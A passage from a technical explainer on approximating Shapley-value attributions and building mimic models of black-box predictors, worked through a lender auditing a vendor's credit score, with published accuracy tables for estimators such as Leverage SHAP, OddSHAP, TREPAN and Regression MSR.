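where γ compares the part of the payoffs that the best linear fit misses with the part that it captures. For an additive model γ is 0 and the attributions are exact. Strong interactions make γ larger, and Musco and Witter found that the errors in their experiments did grow with it. The theorem says how the work grows with the number of features, but not how many queries a lender should pay for, because it leaves out a constant and the lender doesn't know γ in advance. It also doesn't strictly cover the released code, which fixes the number of coalitions of each size. Musco and Witter believe that the guarantee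 still holds there, but they haven't proved it.

They tested the method on eight datasets with XGBoost models, whose true SHAP values they could compute with the tree explainer. With ten coalitions per feature, the average squared errors, relative to the squared size of the attributions, included these:

| Data | Basic Kernel SHAP | SHAP's optimized version | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.030 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
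| Adult income | 0.060 | 0.0104 | 0.0042 |
| Communities | 0.118 | 0.0231 | 0.0139 |

SHAP's optimized code already samples in pairs and avoids repeats, which explains most of its lead over the basic method. Leverage SHAP roughly halved the remaining error on average. On the Communities data, a squared error of 0.0139 still means an error of about 12% of the attributions' overall size, so ten coalitions per feature may be too few for a model like that.

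### Fitting interactions as well

Another way to reduce the error is to fit a nonlinear function. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds columns for interactions, such as one that is 1 only when A and B are both known. After the fit, it divides each interaction's coefficient equally among its features. For AB + C, the regression finds a coefficient of 1 for the pair AB and 1 for C, so A and B get ½ each. The results converge to the exact Shapley values whichever interactions the user includes.

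The paper proves that when coalitions are sampled in pairs, adding all two-feature interactions to the regression does not change Kernel SHAP's attributions. Leaving the interactions out requires far fewer coalitions, because the larger regression needs at least as many coalitions as it has columns, and with 30 features the interactions alone add 435 columns.

The benefit therefore starts with interactions of three features. Fumagalli and colleagues tested PolySHAP on 15 models of tabular data, images and text, explaining 30 predictions from each with budgets of up to 20,000 coalitions. Including all three-feature interactions gave the best results on five of the tabular datasets, which had between 8 and 30 features. With 60 features, the 34,220 possible three-feature interactions exceed the largest budget, so PolySHAP could include only a few and its results improved less.

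OddSHAP, the estimator in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, chooses its interactions more selectively. It samples coalitions in pairs, fits boosted trees to the payoffs, and uses the trees to find the most important interactions with an odd number of features. It then runs a regression on the individual features and these interactions. Each term is built to be purely odd or purely even, so OddSHAP can leave out the even ones. By default it uses one term for every ten coalitions. With 2,281 coalitions and 30 features, that allows 199 interactions.

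The table shows mean squared errors with about 100 coalitions per feature. Permutation sampling, the simplest method, averages each feature's marginal contribution over random orders of adding the features. The models' outputs are on different scales, so errors are comparable only within a row.

| Data | Features | Coalitions | Permutation sampling | Leverage SHAP | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
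| Film reviews (text) | 14 | 1,440 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Real estate | 15 | 1,722 | 5.3 × 10⁻³ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Photographs | 16 | 1,705 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 2,281 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Health survey | 79 | 5,864 | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crime | 101 | 11,126 | 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

OddSHAP's advantage over Leverage SHAP was smallest for the text and image models, which are neural networks. All the tabular models were boosted trees, which probably suit OddSHAP especially well because it uses boosted trees to find interactions. Tree proxies with a residual correction did slightly better than OddSHAP on the text and image models.

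A rival method that assumes there are no interactions among five or more features had less than a sixth of OddSHAP's error on the breast cancer data, but about 35 times its error on the film reviews. A lender that knows nothing about the vendor's model can't tell whether that assumption is safe. With fewer than ten coalitions per feature, OddSHAP falls back on the boosted trees alone, and its regression time grows with the cube of the number of coalitions.

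### Choosing coalitions as the answers come in

All of these estimators fix their sampling method before computing any payoffs. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses earlier results to choose each new pair of coalitions. It maintains a statistical model of the odd part of v, with an estimate of uncertainty for each coalition, and queries the pair expected to reveal most about the Shapley values.

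An earlier version of this approach needed fewer evaluations than standard methods, but could take hours or days to choose them. ShapleyOG cuts that overhead by a factor of up to 1,634. In Rundel and colleagues' tests, it was more accurate on average than the best non-adaptive methods in the same total time, provided that each evaluation of v took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough. With 50 background rows, a tenth of a second per evaluation is two milliseconds per query, and an online scoring service could easily take longer than that.

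Adalina, another 2026 method, adapts to the payoffs while storing only a few numbers per feature, and its query bound grows in proportion to the number of features. Liu and colleagues' EASE, also from 2026, draws a pilot sample with part of its budget, then uses the results to choose both the sampling probabilities and the stand-in function.

### What more coalitions can't fix

All these methods estimate the Shapley values of a given value function v, which is defined partly by the background data. If the reference applicant in the AB + C example had also missed a payment, the lender could eliminate sampling error by querying all eight coalitions, but the missed payment would still get a Shapley value of 0.

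Too few background rows cause a separate error, as they do for the interventional tree algorithm, and more coalitions don't reduce it either. For the tabular models, the errors in the OddSHAP table don't include it, because Fumagalli and colleagues defined v with 50 background rows and measured each estimate against the exact Shapley values of that v. A lender that triples its coalitions but keeps the same 50 background rows will get a more precise estimate of the Shapley values defined by those rows.

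One remedy is to draw a new background row for each coalition instead of running every coalition against the same rows. Covert and Lee developed a regression for payoffs that vary at random in this way and used it for global explanations. The same reasoning applies to marginal SHAP. Each coalition then takes a single query, so the lender can evaluate many more coalitions with the same number of queries, but each payoff is noisier. This spreads the queries over the whole background pool. The lender still has to decide whether that pool should include all past applicants, only those it approved, or only people of a similar age and income.

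## How is a mimic model trained and read?

A mimic model is trained on the black box's predictions instead of real outcomes. A mimic that is a short tree or a linear formula can give rules and thresholds that cover all applicants, but training on a different sample of inputs may produce a different tree that imitates the black box just as well.

The lender that buys its scores from a vendor could build a mimic in five steps:

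1. Choose a set of inputs, such as past applications.
2. Send each one to the vendor and record the score.
3. Fit a simpler model, called the student, to those scores. The vendor's model is the teacher.
4. Compare the student's scores with the vendor's on applications that the student hasn't seen.
5. Read the student by following its rules, looking at its coefficients or running an explainer on it.

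The fourth step is to measure output fidelity. For yes-or-no decisions, this can be the share of cases on which the two models agree, and for scores, it can be the average squared difference between the two models' outputs.

### What the student learns to predict

If S(x) is the black box's score for input x and Ŝ(x) is the student's, training minimizes

(1/T) Σ [ S(x) − Ŝ(x) ]²

over T inputs. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, use this objective. Ordinary training would use the real outcome as the target, for example 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. Suppose the vendor gave a risk score of 0.8 to someone who later repaid in full. A student that gives this borrower 0.1 is a better predictor than the vendor's model but a bad mimic.

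Because the targets come from the black box, the lender doesn't have to wait for loans to mature, and it can label as many made-up applications as it can run through the black box. This helps most near the bottom of a tree, where an ordinary tree learner has to choose splits using the few training rows that get that far. With a mimic, the lender can generate more rows that reach those splits and label them with the black box.

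### Choosing the queries

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes TREPAN, a mid-1990s algorithm that builds a decision tree by querying a neural network. TREPAN considers at least 1,000 examples before each split, adding artificial rows when there are too few training rows. It draws each feature of an artificial row separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, and the row must satisfy the tests higher up the tree.

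TREPAN expands the node with the highest value of

(share of cases that reach the node) × (1 − fidelity at the node)

A node with 70% fidelity that 10% of cases reach scores 0.03, so it comes before a node with 95% fidelity that 40% of cases reach, which scores 0.02. A split can also be a condition such as "at least two of missed payment, high debt and recent bankruptcy".

Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 splits and compared them with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learned trees from the true outcomes.

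| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference on the promoters task wasn't statistically significant. On that task, the tree matched the true answers more often than it matched the network's predictions, so its accuracy is poor evidence that it copied the network's reasoning.

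Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, replaced the separate draws with a mixture of Gaussian distributions fitted to the training data. The mixture can reproduce clusters of similar cases, so it keeps some of the association between features. At each split, the algorithm draws new inputs from the mixture, restricted to inputs that reach that node.

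They compared it with CART, a standard tree learner, which they trained on the black box's predictions for the original rows only. The new algorithm had higher fidelity in all 12 comparisons. For a random forest that classified prostate cancer cases, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as the maximum) was 0.818 with CART and 0.900 with the new algorithm. For a breast cancer forest, it increased only from 0.945 to 0.957.

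Bastani and colleagues also prove that, as the number of samples grows, the extracted tree converges to the tree that the same split-by-split procedure would build with unlimited data. The theorem doesn't establish how close that tree is to the black box. On student grades, the extracted tree's mean squared error was 0.40 when it imitated a forest but 4.27 when it imitated a neural network.

### Auditing without queries

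Tan and colleagues consider an auditor who can't query the black box and has only a dataset that contains its scores. They train a mimic on the scores and a second model of the same type on the real outcomes, then compare the two. Both models are sums of curves, one per feature, with optional terms for pairs of features. The auditor can therefore subtract the outcome model's curve for a feature such as age from the mimic's and see where the black box assigns more risk than the outcomes support.

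The mimic was first tested on scores whose makeup was known. One was a published formula for the risk that a person stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gave 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. From 126,457 stops with 40 features, the mimic recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave 0 to everything else. For a Chicago Police score, the mimic gave no importance to the eight features, including race and sex, that the police said they hadn't used, although those features were predictive in the outcome model.

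COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, was much harder to imitate. No student, not even a random forest, had a typical error below 2 points on the 1-to-10 scale. Adding 3,000 more scored people to the training data only lowered the error from 2.0 to 1.98, so a lack of data probably wasn't the main problem.

Tan and colleagues suspected that features were missing from the data and devised a test for this. If the black box uses a missing feature that also predicts the outcome, the mimic and the outcome model should tend to make large errors on the same people. The correlation between their errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores they audited.

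The COMPAS mimic assigned more risk to African American defendants, and less to white defendants, than the outcome model did. This difference is a reason to investigate COMPAS, but the mimic fits COMPAS too loosely to reveal much about its formula. Missing features correlated with race could produce the same pattern.

### The effect of the region sampled

A student can match the vendor's model on one set of inputs and fail to match it on another. For example, if the vendor's model uses only missed payments and the student uses only debt, they might still agree on 98% of past applicants. TREPAN's artificial rows for the first split would combine missed payments and debt at random, so the two models would agree on only half of them.

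Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, take a middle course. They start from real rows, add random noise to numeric values, and occasionally switch a category to a neighboring one. If each of the lender's two features had a 5% chance of switching, the agreement would be 89%.

Wider sampling makes it easier to tell which feature the black box uses. But a short tree has few splits, and some will go to combinations of feature values that hardly any applicant has. A lender that wants to know how the vendor's model treats the lender's customers should fit and test the mimic on real applications. If it expects a different kind of applicant next year, it also needs inputs that cover them.

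### How MimicExplainer works

The teacher in Microsoft's MimicExplainer can be a model or just its prediction function. Interpret-Community's *interpret_community.mimic package* lists data augmentation (oversampling) as on by default. A second setting limits how many times the package can increase the data size, and its default is 10.

Augmentation adds queries, which matters if the vendor charges for them. But if the package expanded 5,000 applications to 50,000, labeling them all at one cent each would cost $500. That is less than half the cost of explaining one case with the kernel explainer in the earlier 30-feature example.

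In an older version of the code, documented in Interpret-Community's *interpret_community.mimic.models package*, the LightGBM and SGD students are classifiers if the multiclass setting is on and regressors otherwise. A regressor can learn that the vendor gave one refused applicant a score of 0.51 and another 0.99, a difference that the label "refuse" does not show.

For a local explanation, the package runs SHAP's tree explainer on a LightGBM student and its linear explainer on an SGD student. It has two ways to produce a global explanation:

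- If the user supplies no evaluation examples, the package reads importance from the student itself, using LightGBM's own importance scores or the SGD model's coefficients.
- If the user supplies examples, the package computes local explanations for them and aggregates the results. This also gives separate importances for each class.

These are different calculations, so they can rank features differently even though the student is the same.

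The user also chooses the scale of a tree-based student's attributions. For a classifier, the default is log-odds, as in the tree explainer. The "probability" option converts the attributions to probabilities, but Interpret-Community's *interpret_community.mimic.models.lightgbm_model module* describes the conversion as approximate. It can't be exact in general, because the effect of a given change in log-odds on the probability depends on the starting value.

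Suppose a reference applicant has log-odds of refusal of 0, a missed payment adds 3 and a long-standing account subtracts 1. Together, the two features raise the probability of refusal from 0.5 to 0.88. Dividing this rise in proportion to their log-odds contributions gives 0.57 to the missed payment and −0.19 to the account, whereas the exact Shapley values for the probability are 0.53 and −0.15.

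A third option, "teacher_probability", uses the black box's probabilities for the conversion instead of the student's. The attributions may then add up to the right total for the black box even if the student would have scored the applicant quite differently, so the lender should check the student's fidelity separately.

### Students that need an explainer of their own

A loan officer can read a short tree or a short linear model directly, but can interpret a LightGBM student only through SHAP. The SHAP explanation can therefore misrepresent the black box if the student imitates it poorly or if SHAP describes the student inaccurately.

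MimicExplainer's local and global methods return feature importances, even when the student is a readable model such as a decision tree. To see the tree's thresholds, the user has to retrieve the fitted student and print or draw it.

### Size and fidelity

A mimic model has to be small for people to read it, which limits how well it can imitate the black box. In a 2017 workshop paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani and colleagues extracted trees from a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The controller earned a reward of 200, while a 31-node tree used in its place earned 190 and a 7-node tree earned 152.

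A readable mimic model can sometimes imitate a black box almost as accurately as a less readable one. Tan and colleagues imitated the loan ratings of Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, on a scale from 2 to 36. The typical error was 3.27 for a linear mimic, 2.60 for one with a curve for each feature, 2.52 with pairs of features added, and 2.48 for a random forest. Most of the improvement came from allowing curves, and the forest barely improved on the model with pairs.

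A mimic can have a low average error and still be badly wrong for one group of applicants. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) warn in *Context-Adaptive Inference* that one global model fitted to several equally large groups may describe none of them. If a black box's score rises with debt for renters and falls at the same rate for homeowners, a linear mimic might give debt a coefficient of zero.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, distinguishes mimics that only need to score well on test data from exact mimics, which must match the original model on every input. It cites a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer that any random forest or boosted ensemble can be converted into a single equivalent tree of minimal size. But even checking whether a given tree is equivalent to an ensemble is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in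 all cases.

The exact tree may also be too large to read. For example, an ensemble might consist of 21 trees that each test a different yes-or-no feature and decide by majority vote. A single ordinary tree matching this ensemble can stop only once 11 votes agree, so it needs 705,432 leaves. A single TREPAN split could express the same rule as "at least 11 of these 21", so readability depends on the student's form as well as its size.

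### Would the same tree come out again?

Tree learners usually choose one split at a time, and a different split near the top changes everything below it. When two candidates for the first split are equally good, as A and B are for the lender's model f = A AND B, the random sample can determine which one the tree starts with.

Zhou and colleagues work out how many artificial inputs it takes to make a split repeatable. If Δ is the difference in quality between the two best splits, σ its standard deviation for one input, and z a constant set by the tolerated risk of a different choice, the requirement is roughly

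n ≥ 2 (zσ / Δ)²

The factor of 2 appears because both the current sample and the hypothetical new one are random. Halving the difference between the splits quadruples the number of inputs needed. If the splits are exactly tied, as in the lender's example, no number of inputs is enough.

In a simulation with five features, a five-level tree was extracted 100 times from the same random forest. All 100 trees had the same structure only when the algorithm could use up to a million inputs per split. Raising that limit from 10,000 to a million barely changed how often the trees agreed with the forest, which was about 95% of the time, so a test of fidelity would not have revealed the unstable structure.

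Zhou and colleagues also built a short depression questionnaire from 836 patients' answers to 88 questions. With up to 500,000 artificial patients per split, the most common tree appeared in 86 of 100 repetitions. Patients answer at most five questions, and the tree's predictions match the forest's about 90% of the time. The researchers point out that chance matters less if the tree replaces the forest, because the clinic then uses the tree itself to make predictions. If the tree is meant to explain the forest, another run should give the same explanation. The method controls only the randomness of the artificial inputs, so new patients could still change the forest, and the tree with it.

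Bastani and colleagues measured stability as the share of corresponding nodes that had the same test in two extracted trees. For a forest that predicted diabetes risk, stability was 0.52 with 2,000 samples and 0.67 with 20,000, so a third of the nodes still differed. An older extraction method scored 0.22 and 0.25.

Linear students can be unstable too. *φ-Table* (2025) selects the features with the largest SHAP values, fits a surrogate to the black box's predictions using only those features, and refits it on resampled data to see whether the coefficients change. On concrete-strength data, the coefficients were stable but fidelity was only moderate, so the surrogate was reproducible but missed part of the model's behavior. On California housing data, fidelity was also moderate, and the coefficients were the least stable of any dataset. *φ-Table* recommends reporting both fidelity and coefficient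 stability.

Another approach is to search for the best whole tree instead of choosing one split at a time. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) notes that finding an optimal tree is NP-complete, but that faster computers have encouraged work on exact algorithms. These algorithms avoid the errors of split-by-split search, but they can't choose between equally good trees, and the best tree for one sample may not be the best for the next.

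### What a readable mimic adds

SHAP values divide one applicant's score among the input features. A readable tree also shows the thresholds and which groups of people each rule covers. In the pole-balancing example, the 7-node tree reduces to one rule, which moves the cart right exactly when the pole's velocity is at least −0.286 and its angle is at least −0.071. The rule treats left and right differently, which exposed a bias in the controller. Bastani and colleagues traced the bias to simulations in which the cart always drifted left at first.

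The same workshop paper describes a forest deliberately trained to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months using a column it should not have had, the time until the cancer returned. That column appeared in all ten extracted trees and at the top of six. Of the trees extracted from a model of student grades, seven used gender, and in five of those it mattered mainly for students with low marks in another class.

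Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the diabetes tree classified those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on preventing diabetes. A clinic that relied on the model might withdraw preventive care from people who still needed it.

None of these diagnoses was among the forest's 40 most important features by relative influence, because that score is global and the effect was limited to one group. Bastani and colleagues didn't compare the tree with SHAP. SHAP values for individual patients in that group might have shown the effect, but an analyst would have needed to think of looking at those patients together.

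Their user study suggests that people can use such trees. Of 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning, 91% correctly identified which part of the tree applied to a given group of patients, compared with 65% for a similar question about a list of if-then rules. Loan officers might find both tasks harder. A lender that uses a LightGBM student and reads it only through SHAP gets attributions instead of such rules, and they describe a model that it doesn't use to make decisions.

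## When do a mimic's explanations match the model's own?

A mimic's SHAP values match the black box's when the difference between the two models' outputs has small SHAP values. For marginal SHAP, the models have to agree on real applicants and also on hybrid inputs, which combine feature values from different applicants. A mimic's explanations can therefore be wrong even when it reproduces nearly every real decision.

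### The residual identity

Let f be the black box, g the mimic, and r = f − g the residual, the part of the black box's output that the mimic misses. A coalition's payoff is an average of model outputs, so the payoffs for g and r add up to the payoff for f. Shapley values are weighted sums of payoffs, so they add up in the same way:

SHAP(f) = SHAP(g) + SHAP(f − g)

For a model f and its mimic g, SHAP(f) = SHAP(g) + SHAP(f − g). This holds for every feature and every applicant, with marginal or conditional SHAP, as long as all three terms use the same value function, background data and output scale. A lender that explains its mimic gets SHAP(g), so the error in its explanation of the model is SHAP(f − g).

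The attribution errors across all features add up to r(x) − E[r], the residual for this applicant minus the average residual. A mimic that scores every input 0.1 too high has no attribution error, because its residual is constant. If a mimic gets both the applicant's score and the average score right, its attributions add up to the correct total, but every one of them can still be wrong.

### A mimic that is right 98% of the time

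Suppose the black box f is model A and the mimic g is model B from the earlier comparison. The two agree on 98 of every 100 past applicants. The squared residual averages 0.02 and the black box's outputs have a variance of 0.25, so R² is 1 − 0.02/0.25 = 0.92. Many lenders would accept a mimic with these figures.

For the applicant with both problems, marginal SHAP gives:

| Function | v(∅) | v({A}) | v({B}) | v({A,B}) | Missed payment | High debt |
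|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box, A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mimic, B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Residual, A − B | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The mimic's explanation attributes the whole prediction to debt, although the black box does not use debt. The error comes from the coalitions with one known feature. When only the missed payment is known, half the hybrids combine it with low debt. The black box outputs 1 for these hybrids and the mimic outputs 0, but real applicants with this combination are so rare that they hardly affect the fidelity score.

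Testing the mimic on hybrids would reveal the problem. If the lender picks an applicant, a background row and one of the four coalitions at random, the models agree on only 74% of the resulting inputs and R² falls to −0.04, which means the mimic does slightly worse than a constant guess of 0.5.

Explaining more applicants doesn't fix the mismatch. For every possible applicant, the black box's SHAP values are 0.5 or −0.5 for the missed payment and 0 for the debt, while the mimic's are 0 for the missed payment and 0.5 or −0.5 for the debt. Ranking the features by the mimic's average absolute SHAP value therefore also puts them in the wrong order.

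This example is extreme, because a tree learner that had both columns would learn A, which fits perfectly. The mimic might be g = B if the lender's data lacked payment records. A milder version is easier to produce. If half the trees in an ensemble could split only on debt, the mimic might be close to ½A + ½B. Its R² would be 0.98, and it would still attribute 0.25 to each feature.

### When the error is small

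If the mimic is within ε of the black box on every hybrid of the applicant and the background rows, no attribution is off by more than 2ε. This is because the two models' payoffs then differ by at most ε for any set of features, so adding a feature can't change the difference by more than 2ε. The lender can estimate the typical gap between the models by sending some hybrids to the vendor. It can also add hybrids to the mimic's training data, although a small mimic may then fit real applicants less well.

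With conditional SHAP, the residual on real applicants is enough to bound the attribution errors. For any one order in which the features join, their contributions to the residual are uncorrelated, and the variances of those contributions add up to the residual's variance. Averaging over orders can't increase that total. So if the lender squares the attribution errors, adds them over features and averages over applicants, the result is at most the residual's variance. For f = A and g = B, that limit is 0.02 and the actual figure is 0.011. With marginal SHAP, the same calculation gives 0.5, which is 25 times the residual's variance.

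Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) give the general theory in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*. They measure the distance between two models by their average squared difference and study when a small distance guarantees similar explanations. For conditional SHAP, it does so when the average is taken over the real data. For marginal SHAP, the average has to be taken over a mixture that includes the hybrids from every coalition. If only the real data are used, the difference between the models' marginal SHAP values can be arbitrarily large relative to the distance, and the explanation may not be well defined. For example, if debt and missed payments always occurred together, f = A and g = B would agree on every applicant and still have different marginal SHAP values.

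Independent features remove the difficulty, because the hybrids then follow the same distribution as real applicants. Dependence within groups of features can also be handled. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that the marginal and conditional games coincide if the groups are independent of each other and each counts as one player. Fidelity on real data then limits the error for both games. If debt and missed payments share a single attribution, it is the same for the black box and the mimic, but the lender can't tell from it which of the two columns the vendor uses.

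### Errors that a perfect mimic can still have

The identity breaks down if the lender uses different value functions for the two models. This can happen when it explains a tree-based mimic with path-dependent values, which can differ between trees that compute the same function. The total error is then

SHAP(f − g) + [ SHAP(g) − path-dependent values of g ]

Even if the mimic equals the black box on every possible input, only the first term disappears. In the earlier A AND B example, a perfect mimic could give the missed payment 0.495 instead of 0.255. The sign can also be wrong. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructs two trees that make identical predictions but give the same feature path-dependent values of opposite sign. Retraining a mimic could replace one such tree with the other without changing fidelity.

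A change of output scale adds an error of its own. Suppose both models have log-odds of refusal of 3A + 1.4B − 5, half of the background rows have A = 1, and none has B = 1. For an applicant with both, the marginal attributions are:

| Output explained | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Probability | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The two features swap ranks, so a lender that explains its mimic in log-odds may name a different main reason than it would if it explained the vendor's probabilities, though each explanation is correct on its own scale.

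### Correcting the mimic with sampled residuals

The identity also implies a remedy, which is to estimate the missing term and add it back. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) does this with a separate mimic for each explained case. As in Kernel SHAP's regression, the inputs are coalitions and the targets are their payoffs v(S). But the mimic can be an ensemble of trees instead of a linear function, because Shapley values are also easy to compute for trees.

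The method, Regression MSR, starts by writing Shapley's formula as one weighted sum over all coalitions:

φᵢ(v) = Σ aᵢ(S) v(S)

The weight aᵢ(S) is (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! if S contains feature i, and −|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! if it doesn't. Every payoff therefore helps to estimate every feature's value, which explains the "maximum sample reuse" in the name. For a fitted function h and m sampled coalitions, the estimate is

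φᵢ(h) + (1/m) Σ aᵢ(S) [ v(S) − h(S) ] / D(S)

where D(S) is the probability of drawing S. The first term is the mimic's exact Shapley value, and the second estimates the Shapley value of what the mimic misses.

Suppose h has the same payoffs as the bad mimic g = B, and the program draws each of the four coalitions with probability ¼. The weights on the model's payoff minus h's are ½ or −½, so dividing by ¼ makes them 2 or −2. Drawing {A} gives a correction of 2 × 0.5 = 1, drawing {B} gives −2 × −0.5 = 1, and the other two coalitions give 0. The average correction is 0.5, which is the difference between the model's value and the mimic's value of 0. But a single draw gives either 0 or 1, so correcting a mimic this bad takes many samples.

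The function h is a stand-in like those discussed for Kernel SHAP, so the estimate needs fewer samples when the mimic's residuals are smaller. The estimate is unbiased for any h, as long as the program fixes h before it draws the coalitions. In principle, a lender could start with the SHAP values of its existing mimic for all applicants and use the vendor's answers only to estimate the residual term.

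### Why the correction needs fresh coalitions

Trees fit their training points closely, so residuals computed on the training coalitions are too small. The correction then leaves the estimate too close to the mimic's own value.

Cross-fitting avoids this. Witter and colleagues split the coalitions into ten parts, train on nine, calculate the residuals on the tenth, repeat until each part has been held out once, and average the ten results. Their code draws distinct coalitions, so it counts the training residuals exactly and uses the tenth part to represent only the coalitions it never drew. Treating the tenth part as typical of all coalitions would add a new bias, because trees tend to have larger residuals on coalitions left out of training.

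For trees, cross-fitting was more accurate than training and correcting on all the samples in 90 of 112 combinations of dataset and weighting scheme (Shapley values use one of several ways to weight coalitions). The typical error without cross-fitting was 1.8 times as large. Cross-fitting took between 2.6 and 9.9 times as long to run, but it needs no extra queries, so it suits a lender whose main cost is the vendor's fee. Cross-fitting matters much less for linear functions. With Shapley weights and a linear fit to all the samples, the correction is exactly zero and the method reduces to Leverage SHAP.

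The paper also proves that with k parts and at least k²n/(εδ) coalitions, the squared error is at most ε times a weighted squared residual, with probability 1 − δ. With ten parts and the main experiment's budget of 40 coalitions per feature, ε has to be more than 2.5. The bound is therefore more useful for showing what the error depends on than for choosing a budget.

### Results on eight datasets

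The experiments explained predictions relative to a single baseline case, so each coalition took one query. For the four datasets with fewer than 30 features, the black boxes were neural networks, and the researchers computed the true Shapley values using every possible coalition. For the others, the black boxes were random forests, whose Shapley values can be computed exactly from the trees. The table shows the average squared error relative to the squared size of the attributions, with 40 coalitions per feature. Tree MSR is Regression MSR with boosted trees.

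| Data | Features | Kernel SHAP | Leverage SHAP | Tree MSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12 | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Forest fires | 13 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Real estate | 15 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Bike sharing | 16 | 2.8 × 10⁻³ | 1.9 × 10⁻³ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 2.3 × 10⁻³ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Independent | 60 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
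| Health survey | 79 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Communities | 101 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

Averaged over the datasets, Tree MSR's error was 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. The gain ranged from almost nothing on the Independent data to a factor of about 280 on the health survey. Tree MSR fits trees, so it suits random forests, but it also did better on three of the four neural networks.

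The mimic method needs enough coalitions to train its trees. With about five per feature or fewer, it was less accurate than Kernel SHAP. The main experiments started at ten per feature, and at the smaller budgets it was roughly as accurate as older methods. Its lead grew as the budget increased. For a model with 30 features and 50 background rows, using 40 coalitions per feature would take 60,000 queries to explain one refusal.

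Fumagalli and colleagues got a less favorable result for the same method when they tested OddSHAP on breast cancer data, with an error about nine times higher than Leverage SHAP's. They explained boosted trees instead of a random forest and used 50 background rows instead of one baseline, so the ranking of these methods evidently depends on the model and the value function as well as the data.

### Tree mimics without a correction

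The OddSHAP tests also included trees that return their own Shapley values without a correction, so the correction's contribution can be measured. Adding the residual term reduced the error on all eight models, by a factor of between 1.4 and 12. Without it, the trees did worse than Leverage SHAP's linear regression on seven of the eight. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that if the trees can't represent the payoffs exactly, their Shapley values may never converge to the right ones, however many queries the user makes.

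*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) also fits boosted trees to the coalitions of a single input and leaves out the correction, but it is mainly meant to find interactions. To explain language models whose inputs may have hundreds of words, it hides random sets of words, records the model's output each time, and fits the trees to the results. It then rewrites the trees as a sum of interaction terms and keeps the largest ones. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy in two of the tasks.

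Trees work well here because the interactions tend to be nested. In samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, when an interaction was important, more than 80% of the slightly smaller combinations within it were important too. Tree learners build up combinations one split at a time, so they find such patterns with little data. ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many queries as SPEX, an earlier method for finding interactions, and was 15 to 25% better than a Lasso at predicting the model's outputs when new sets of words were hidden.

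That success doesn't guarantee accurate Shapley values. ProxySPEX hides each word with a probability of one half, so for a text of 256 words, almost every test hides between 100 and 156. Shapley's formula gives equal total weight to every coalition size, including those with only a few words known or only a few hidden. As with the lender's hybrids, the mimic could be accurate on the inputs used to test it but inaccurate on others that affect the attributions. Witter and colleagues say that ProxySPEX beats Kernel SHAP with up to about five coalitions per feature but does worse than it with more. ProxySPEX may therefore be a good choice when queries are scarce, which is when Tree MSR does badly.

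### A surrogate for conditional SHAP

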